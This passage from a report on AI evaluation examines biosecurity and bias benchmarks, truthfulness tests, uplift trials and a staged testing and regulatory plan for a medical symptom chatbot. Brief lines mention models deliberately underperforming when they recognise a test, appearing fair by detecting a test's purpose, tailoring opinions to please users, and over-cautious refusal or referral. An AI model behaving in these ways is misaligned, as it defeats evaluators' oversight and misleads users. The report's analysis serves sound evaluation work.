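Clues in the options can inflate WMDP scores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three open models the biology options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 items. With random guessing, all three would be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 items, leaving a cleaner test of 868, although the Ukrainian results suggest that stronger models may still find clues in it. An inflated score makes a model look more knowledgeable, and so more dangerous, than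 it is. It can also hide the benefit of a safeguard, because a model that has lost the hazardous knowledge can still use clues in the options to answer correctly.

A knowledge test can also miss progress in practical skills. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nova Premier scored only 2 points higher than the earlier Nova Pro on WMDP's biology questions and 3 points higher on its chemistry questions. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 14 points higher (48% compared with 34%).

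### What novices could do with a model's help

Uplift studies measure how much better people perform with a model than with the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. They worked on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, participants with models beat experts who had no AI.

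That is a very large gain, but on five of the eight benchmarks people selected answers from a list. If a model does well on such questions, a novice can copy its answers without any laboratory skill. Even so, models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, as they did in the Oxford trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet either alone or with the leading models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for a workflow with potential for misuse. They received safety training but no protocols and no help from scientists.

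Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

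The trial had only nine successes in total, so its results are consistent with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling of the completion rate. A fourfold gain in the laboratory is unlikely for these models and users. The two studies used models of the same generation, so a computer-based test can show a dramatic gain while physical work shows a modest one at most. For novices in 2025, high scores on biology benchmarks therefore overstated the immediate practical risk.

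That conclusion may not last, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and people may learn to use them better. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also point out that a test with a single prompt can understate risk, because someone with bad intentions can question several models for hours, compare their answers and ask for help when something fails. Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. They already have the manual skills whose absence held the participants back, and might gain more from the same knowledge.

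### Using a low score to rule out a danger

A low score can be more informative than a high one here, as it was for medical advice. If dangerous help requires certain knowledge and a fair test shows that the model lacks it, the model can't give that help. A high score shows only that the model meets one of the requirements.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model could give dangerous help. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would score above a certain threshold. After a high score, the chance of danger is

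0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 28%.

After a low score, it is

0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 3%.

The high score barely changes the estimated chance of danger, while the low score removes most of it. The low score is this reassuring only if dangerous models almost never score low. If 30% of them did, the chance of danger after a low score would be 16%, only slightly lower than before the test.

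Dangerous models can score low for several reasons. A model may refuse to answer, and a scoring program may count the refusal as a mistake. Developers of the Code World Model checked for this and found refusals in only one comparison model, on 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. The scoring method can also hide knowledge. The Beam report scores the chemistry questions by the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so the model can't work out an answer in writing. A model could also deliberately answer badly if it recognised the test.

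Even a genuine low score applies only to the system tested. Someone can later connect the model to a search engine or train it further on the missing material. The questions may also leave out the most important skills, such as helping with a failed experiment, so a model that recalls facts poorly could still help someone who has a textbook.

Another common argument in these reports is that the new model is no more capable than models already available. Code World Model's score of 78% is too high to show that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. It supports only the claim that the release adds little to what anyone can already download. That can be a reasonable basis for a decision, but not if the existing models are dangerous or the new one is better at something the test doesn't cover. For models that already score near the top, WMDP can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, so the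 decision has to rest on uplift trials and tests of practical tasks.

### Bias tests and decisions about people

Developers use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) to judge whether a model relies on stereotypes. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports that it has 58,492 items covering nine characteristics, such as age, race and disability, and two combinations of them. Each item offers one answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". For example, a text might describe an older and a younger applicant, followed by a question about who struggled with the computer. If the text doesn't include that information, the right answer is "unknown". A second version of the text includes it.

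*MASCRDM* (2026) sets out the bias score for the items where the text doesn't say:

bias score = 100 × (1 − A) × (2r − 1)

A is the share of these items answered "unknown", and r is the share of the other answers that fit the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" on 90 of 100 items, picks the stereotype on 8 and goes against it on 2, then r is 0.8 and the score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, whatever it would do if it had to choose, and so does a model that chooses between the two people at random.

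An employer filling one vacancy has to choose a candidate and can't answer "unknown". *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) therefore removes that option from ambiguous BBQ items, so that any preference shows in the model's answers. If the model in the example had the same leaning when forced to choose, it would pick the stereotyped answer 80 times in 100.

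Hiring tests have found preferences that a stereotype score could easily miss. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Compared with human employers in decades of experiments, the models reversed racial discrimination, gave women a larger advantage and penalised disability less. On BBQ, preferences that follow a stereotype score positive and those that go against it score negative, so a model that treats applicants unequally in both directions could average near zero across groups. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) avoids this by averaging the absolute values of the scores.

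In the same study, models sometimes avoided a choice even in realistic decisions. When told to select one candidate for a job or a home, they still returned 1,437 equal verdicts. Of these, 89% gave both candidates an identical outcome, and 46% mentioned demographics or discrimination. Such a model may look fair in a test because it detects what the test is about. An employer's software might then force a choice by ranking the candidates on some other number, and the test would not have checked that ranking.

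A good BBQ score is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the risk of using a model in software that selects people. A tester who removes the "unknown" option can overstate the risk if the finished product would let the model decline to answer. A proper study of whether BBQ scores predict how models treat job applicants would run the same models on BBQ and on matched job applications, and check whether the models with better BBQ scores treat applicants more equally.

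### Truthfulness tests that give away the answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Lin and colleagues designed the test mainly for free-form answers, but many researchers came to use a multiple-choice version because it is easier to score. Public rankings use results from this version to compare how truthful models are.

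*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory get 79.6% of the multiple-choice items right without the questions. One rule eliminates options that mean the same thing, such as "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", because only one option can be correct. Another picks the option that differs most from the rest. When a language model applied the rules, it got about two thirds of the items right, still far above the 22% expected from guessing.

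The benchmark's builders responded with a new version that has one correct and one incorrect option. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models did better on it, and concludes that models had not gained much from the extra options in the old version. But guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Shortcuts could have raised its old score by several points and it would still do better on the new version, so the comparison is weak evidence that the old scores were sound.

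The new version also contains clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, and it got 83% of the items right, where chance is 50%. In *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), a simple statistical classifier got 68.9% of the 790 pairs right using only six features of the wording, such as the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. Negation mattered most, according to the paper's summary, since 25% of the true answers open with a negation and only 6% of the false ones do.

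A true answer to a question about a misconception often begins with "no", so the clue comes partly from the subject. The classifiers were also trained in a way that an ordinary model taking the test is not. Their results show that the clues exist, but not how much any given model uses them. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest clues, 476 pairs remained, and the ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.915). The test may therefore be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they will be truthful.

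Models appear less truthful when they answer reworded questions in their own words, as Faghih and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 showed. A high multiple-choice score is therefore likely to overstate truthfulness. The benchmark's builders say it covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness. It doesn't test, for instance, whether a model invents a court case to support a legal argument.

### Questionnaires about values

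Researchers also give models questionnaires about moral or political views to check whether training has produced the values a developer intended. There is less evidence on whether these results carry over to actual use than there is for knowledge tests. The questions often have no correct answer, and a forced choice can produce an opinion that the model would not express if it could explain both sides or ask what the user meant. A change in the answer is hard to interpret because it may reflect a weak preference or none.

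The moral-choice audit that dropped BBQ's "unknown" option deals with part of this problem by adding text that pushes the model towards one answer and, separately, towards the other. A model that follows the push in both directions has less stable values than its answers to a neutral questionnaire suggest. But the model still chooses between only two options, and in conversation the push usually comes from the user. In Gema and colleagues' study, models sometimes adapted their free-form opinions to information about a user's preferences, which a questionnaire without a user can't detect.

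A questionnaire may therefore overstate risk when it forces a model to take an extreme position, and understate it when a model gives approved answers to familiar questions but agrees with a user who wants to hear something else. To tell which is happening, testers would have to give the model requests for advice on the same issues from users with different views, and have people judge what the replies recommend.

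## Deciding what evidence a deployment needs

Suppose a public health service wants to offer adults a chatbot that asks about new symptoms and recommends self-care, a pharmacist, a doctor's appointment or the emergency department. The model behind it scores 90% on MedQA. The service can run the remaining checks in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, so that it doesn't pay for expensive tests on a model that fails a cheap one.

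### Six stages for a symptom-advice chatbot

The limits and costs in this table are rough illustrations. Clinicians and patients would need to agree on their own before testing starts.

| Stage | Question | Pass rule | Cost | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define use and harms | Who will use it, and what could go wrong? | Written list of users, exclusions, harms and limits | A few weeks of meetings | Nobody can name the error that would stop the launch |
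| 2. Screen with a benchmark | Does the model lack basic knowledge? | 80% on MedQA questions without options | A day or two | The score collapses when the options disappear |
| 3. Test stability | Do the same facts get the same advice? | Advice changes hardly more often between wordings than between identical runs | 15,000 replies, 50 hours of clinicians' time | A typo turns "emergency department" into "rest" |
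| 4. Grade conversations | Does it ask for missing facts and advise safely? | No unsafe advice in 300 emergencies | 330 hours of doctors' time | It never asks how the headache began |
| 5. Run a user trial | Do people choose better care than they would without it? | The trial rules out a 5-point rise in people who choose too little care in emergencies | Several months | The chatbot mentions a haemorrhage and the user stays at home |
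| 6. Release in stages | Does it stay safe in use? | Serious failures stay below the agreed limit before each expansion | Permanent staff | A model update changes the advice |

Stage 3 would use 300 real messages in five versions, with each version run ten times. A clinician would spend ten minutes per message checking that every version keeps the same facts. In stage 4, two doctors would each review 1,000 conversations, spending ten minutes on each. Stage 5 would need about 1,300 emergency answers per group to rule out a 5-point rise in the share of people who choose too little care, if that share is 30% in both groups. Payments like those in the Oxford trial would total only about £3,000, so most of the cost is for the time doctors spend writing and checking the scenarios.

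The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar sequence. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes benchmarks first, then tests in increasingly realistic clinical settings, then monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the first two steps are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation.

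The FDA's approach also helps with stage 1, because the agency considers what a product does and how bad a wrong answer would be. According to a consulting firm's account, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash counts as low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care counts as high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. A chat that starts with general information can also drift into telling someone what to do, so the service should use realistic conversations to define the use.

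The benchmark in stage 2 can be used only to reject a model. A stricter pass mark would add little, since MedQA scores in the Oxford trial were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the chatbots.

### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose chatbot A makes ten errors in 1,000 conversations, each of which sends someone with a cold to a doctor. Chatbot B makes two, and both times it tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to rest. B is more accurate, at 99.8% compared with 99.0%. If clinicians give a needless appointment a weight of 1 and a missed emergency a weight of 1,000, the total harm is

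A: 10 × 1 = 10, and B: 2 × 1,000 = 2,000.

The weights are a judgment, but almost any sensible choice reverses the ranking.

Too much caution also does harm. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would be useless, even though it would never miss a haemorrhage. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering errors of too much caution as well as too little, since needless referrals can cause anxiety, use up resources and erode trust.

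A weighted total of errors needs a separate limit on the worst ones. Without that limit, avoiding 1,000 needless appointments could offset a missed haemorrhage in a chatbot's total.

### Rubrics for whole replies

A reply about a headache can be good in some respects and dangerous in others, so a single right answer isn't enough to grade it. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades replies with rubrics that list what a reply should or shouldn't contain. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, more than 48,000 in all. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the tested model replies to the user's last message, GPT-4.1 decides which criteria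 the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

A hypothetical rubric for the student with the sudden headache might give 10 points for recommending emergency care, 7 for asking how the pain began, 3 for plain language, and −8 for suggesting rest at home, for a maximum of 20. A reply that recommends emergency care in plain language but asks nothing gets 13 points, or 65%. A reply that asks about the onset in plain language but recommends nothing gets 10 points, or 50%. That is only 15 percentage points lower, although the reply gives the patient no advice. If it also suggests rest, its score falls to 2 points, or 10%.

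OpenAI published these results with GPT-5 in 2025. HealthBench Hard is a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

The same model can therefore score 46% or 96%, depending on the conversations and criteria, so the percentage is not the share of patients who would get safe advice. The averages also hide unreliable replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for context.

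Poor context awareness matters most for patients who leave out details. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-5 without added guidance scored 0.64 for accuracy but 0.23 for context awareness. HealthBench ends after one model reply, so it can't show whether the user would have answered a good question or followed good advice.

In 2026, OpenAI introduced a successor to HealthBench based on doctors' chats with models. In *HealthBench Professional*, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that the best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were deliberately trying to make models fail, and at least three physicians reviewed every example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). For a symptom service, the original HealthBench is still the closer match, because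 doctors describe cases differently from patients. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists two further successors, MentalHealthBench for conversations about mental health and LiveMedBench, which was designed to avoid contamination.

### How far to trust the grader

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports disagreement in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, each judged by two to five physicians. In OpenAI's own check, physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75% of the time, and the model grader agreed with them about as often. A grader that matches this level of agreement may still be unreliable, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time. The grader did better in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 82,500 test decisions, scoring 0.84 and 0.81 against two groups of physicians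 on a scale where 1 is perfect and met and unmet criteria count equally.

Changing the grader can change scores substantially. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a test of health conversations with adolescents in which a new grader changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that scores for open-ended medical answers depended heavily on the grader. But *Health-SCORE* reached the same conclusions about which method was better when o3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader in its HealthBench comparison.

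These findings are compatible, since a strict grader can lower every score without changing the order. An imperfect grader may therefore be good enough for a service that compares two chatbots, but not for one with a fixed pass mark, which should set the mark only after its own doctors have graded a sample.

Graders may also favour long replies or replies from their own model family. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) describes the bias towards long replies, along with differences in leniency between models and clinicians. Bias towards the grader's own family could affect HealthBench Professional, because its recommended grader, GPT-5.4, is also the model on which the winning system is built. An unrelated grader would make the comparison with physicians more convincing. The FDA's paper also supports using independent graders, whether human or model.

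Rubrics can also miss errors that nobody expected, such as an invented drug interaction in a reply that meets every criterion. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) investigates such blind spots by having one model insert errors into another's answers. In a test of three graders on HealthBench, only GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model differed significantly from each other.

The symptom service should therefore write rubrics for conversations from its own phone line or website and have doctors look for any unsafe statement, whether or not the rubric lists it. A conversation with even one unsafe statement should fail, however many points the rest of it earns.

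### Declining to answer and referring to a person

A chatbot can lower its risk by passing uncertain cases to a nurse. If p is the chance that its advice is wrong, H the harm of wrong advice and C the cost of a referral, it should refer when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If a nurse's call has a weight of 1 and a missed emergency has a weight of 1,000, the chatbot should refer any case where it estimates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing an emergency. If the worst likely result is a week of an untreated rash, with a weight of 5, it can answer when the chance of error is below 20%. A single confidence threshold for all complaints would be too strict for rashes or too lax for headaches.

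The benefit depends on whether the chatbot refers the right cases to nurses. Suppose it would give unsafe advice in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and it refers 200. If it chose the 200 at random, about 16 unsafe answers would remain among the other 800, so the error rate would still be 2%. If the referrals included 14 of the 20, six would remain, and the error rate would be 0.75%. At ten minutes a call, either version would take about 33 hours of nurses' time. Testers should report the share of cases referred together with the error rate among the rest, because either figure alone can look good for a bad system.

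The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, and the study of noisy text and confidence thresholds showed how confident errors get past it. Fixed rules can catch some of these errors, for example by referring any patient who reports a sudden severe headache, whatever the model's confidence. These fixed rules depend on what the patient mentions, so the chatbot also has to ask how the headache began. A nurse who calls back after six hours doesn't protect a patient with a haemorrhage, so when nobody is available, the chatbot should send patients with possible emergencies straight to hospital.

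Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed tests treat false confidence as a safety failure but also penalise refusing too often. The pass rule for stage 4 should include both criteria.

### How many flawless conversations are enough

Serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a flawless run would have only a 5% chance:

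(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. A model that answered all 1,273 MedQA test items correctly could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 0.24%, or about 240 failures a month in a service with 100,000 monthly conversations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000, or ten failures a month, would take about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. With one failure, the bound becomes 4.74/n, and the test would need about 47,000 conversations.

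A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure.

The calculation also requires the trials to be a random sample of the conversations the service will have. MedQA items are not such a sample, because exam boards wrote them and supplied complete facts and a list of possible answers. Thirty thousand correct exam answers would tightly bound the failure rate on exam questions but would not bound it on patients' messages.

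Paraphrasing a small set of cases doesn't solve the problem, because the results are not independent. With m versions of each case and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the effective number of trials is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a tester writes 300 versions of each of 100 cases and ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 conversations provide as much information as about 970 independent ones. The bound is then 0.31%, which is worse than the bound from MedQA's 1,273 items. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures and has to assume a value.

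Missed failures also weaken the bound. If the graders notice only 70% of unsafe replies, the bound becomes 3/(0.7n), so a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 43,000 conversations.

The service can test fewer conversations by testing emergencies separately. Suppose 2% of conversations involve an emergency and the failure that matters is missing one. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain about 600 emergencies. If the service instead collects 600 real emergencies from its records and the chatbot misses none, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.5% of emergencies. That is 0.5% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000, of all conversations. The 300 emergencies in stage 4 give a bound of 1% of emergencies. The test cases must resemble the emergencies users will describe, including the vague ones. This test doesn't cover dangerous advice about mild complaints.

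Such large samples make sense only for a system that has already passed a small test. If a chatbot missed 52% of emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in its triage test, ten independent emergency cases would reveal at least one miss more than 99.9% of the time.

### Release and monitoring

Stage 6 can begin with shadow deployment, in which the chatbot writes replies to real messages but only the nurses see those replies. The service can then let nurses approve each reply, open the chatbot to a small share of users, and later expand to more. Shadow deployment supplies the representative conversations needed for the rare-failure calculation, though it can't show how patients would react to the replies.

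According to Lenz, the FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring, which are repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of conversations, and watching for declining performance. Random review is a poor way to find rare failures. If clinicians read 100 conversations a week and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, they will find one about every two years, while the service produces ten such conversations a month. Hospital records, used with patients' consent, are a better source because they can identify people who arrived as emergencies shortly after the chatbot told them to stay at home.

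The supplier may also update the model, and then the earlier results no longer apply to the product. The contract should fix the model version and require notice of changes, so that the service can repeat stages 2 to 4 before it accepts an update.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's main text on accuracy is Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them.

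Article 15 has no minimum score and no required test. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines why the article's broad terms are difficult to put into practice. A developer could report a model's accuracy on MedQA, but that figure would be weak evidence that the model is resilient to the way patients write.

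Medical software is high-risk under the Act if it needs an outside body to assess its conformity, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

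- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would matter to a public health service. The EU's law on medical devices continues to apply alongside the Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

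In the United States, the rules depend on whether the chatbot is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves this open for many products, and that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new requirements.

Existing device law still applies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most AI devices so far have counted as moderate risk and generally reach the market through a notification that compares them with an existing device. The highest-risk class requires clinical evidence. Chatbots have little precedent. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes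 it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only over what counts as generative AI.

If the FDA adopts its current ideas, it will ask for much more than a benchmark score. Developers would test the finished product, with its instructions and settings, instead of the model alone. The proposed benchmarks include repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in input order, as well as long conversations, follow-up questions, unit conversions, dialects and different levels of literacy. Clinical tests could range from using old patient records to holding conversations with trained actors and, for some products, running a prospective study. The FDA has not decided how large these studies should be.

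The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary advice on measurement. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide whose comment period closed in March 2026. A companion publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from generalized accuracy, which is the accuracy expected on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because it has to allow for the choice of questions. NIST estimated both from the results of 22 models on three benchmarks, using a statistical method that also estimates how difficult each question is.

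For MedQA, the wider set would be other exam questions, not patients' messages. NIST's ARIA programme comes closer to real use by combining human testers with expert review (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). None of this provides a pass mark. The July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out how to interpret results.

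### System cards and safety cases

Developers usually release a new model with a system card that describes the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's HealthBench scores for GPT-5 are typical of the medical evidence developers publish. These scores measure the model, but patients use a product that adds instructions, referral rules and sources of information. Google's trial of two chatbots built on the same model showed that these additions can matter a great deal.

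The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models, and that product makers could then refer to those files. According to Innolitics, the files could include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and a commitment to announce updates. The product maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

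A safety case is a better format for a launch decision. It sets out a claim about one use, the evidence for it, the assumptions and the remaining doubts. For the symptom service, the claim might be that in the first 10,000 conversations, users with an emergency will be no more likely to choose too little care than people who use the existing phone line. The user trial would support that claim directly. The argument would also cover whether the scenarios resembled real cases, whether the graders noticed unsafe advice and whether the launched version is the one that was tested. A reviewer can challenge any of these points, which is much harder to do with a page of average scores.

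The reports on Code World Model and Beam have some of this structure, but their claims are about mass harm, so they don't support using a language model to advise patients.

### The cost of waiting

This testing delays a service that might help people. If a chatbot raised the share of people who choose the right care from 43% to 53%, each month of delay for 100,000 users would mean 10,000 fewer good decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules which are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 responses to its paper, including the Chamber's, and their advice varied widely.

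Innolitics wants most of the testing to happen after launch. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of a product in one group of people, can bankrupt a small company, and can't anticipate every failure. The firm helps manufacturers get products approved, so it has an interest in lighter requirements, but it is right that such a study covers only one version and one group. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices.

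Monitoring can replace some of the early tests but not the comparison with existing help. If 30% of users with emergencies stay at home, the service's records won't show whether 20% or 40% would have done so without the chatbot. The 10,000 good decisions in the example also depend on the chatbot working. The three chatbots in the Oxford trial did not improve people's choices, so by that measure delaying their launch would have done no harm.

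The argument about existing help applies more strongly to the pass rule. A limit of one missed emergency in 10,000 conversations may be stricter than any nurse or search engine could meet, and insisting on it could deny people a chatbot that is better than the help they have now. The FDA is considering a panel of clinicians or a median clinician as the standard for open-ended answers. That standard is fair for a chatbot that replaces a clinician, but too strict for one that people will use at night instead of a search engine.

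A health service can also shorten the delay by making the release a trial. Once the chatbot has passed the first four stages and a small trial with written scenarios, the service can offer it to a random half of its website's visitors and give the other half the existing advice pages. If 2% of visitors have an emergency, the comparison in stage 5 would need about 130,000 visitors, or around six weeks at 100,000 a month. The service could use hospital records to see what people in both groups did, and stop the trial early if chatbot users were staying at home with emergencies more often than the other group.
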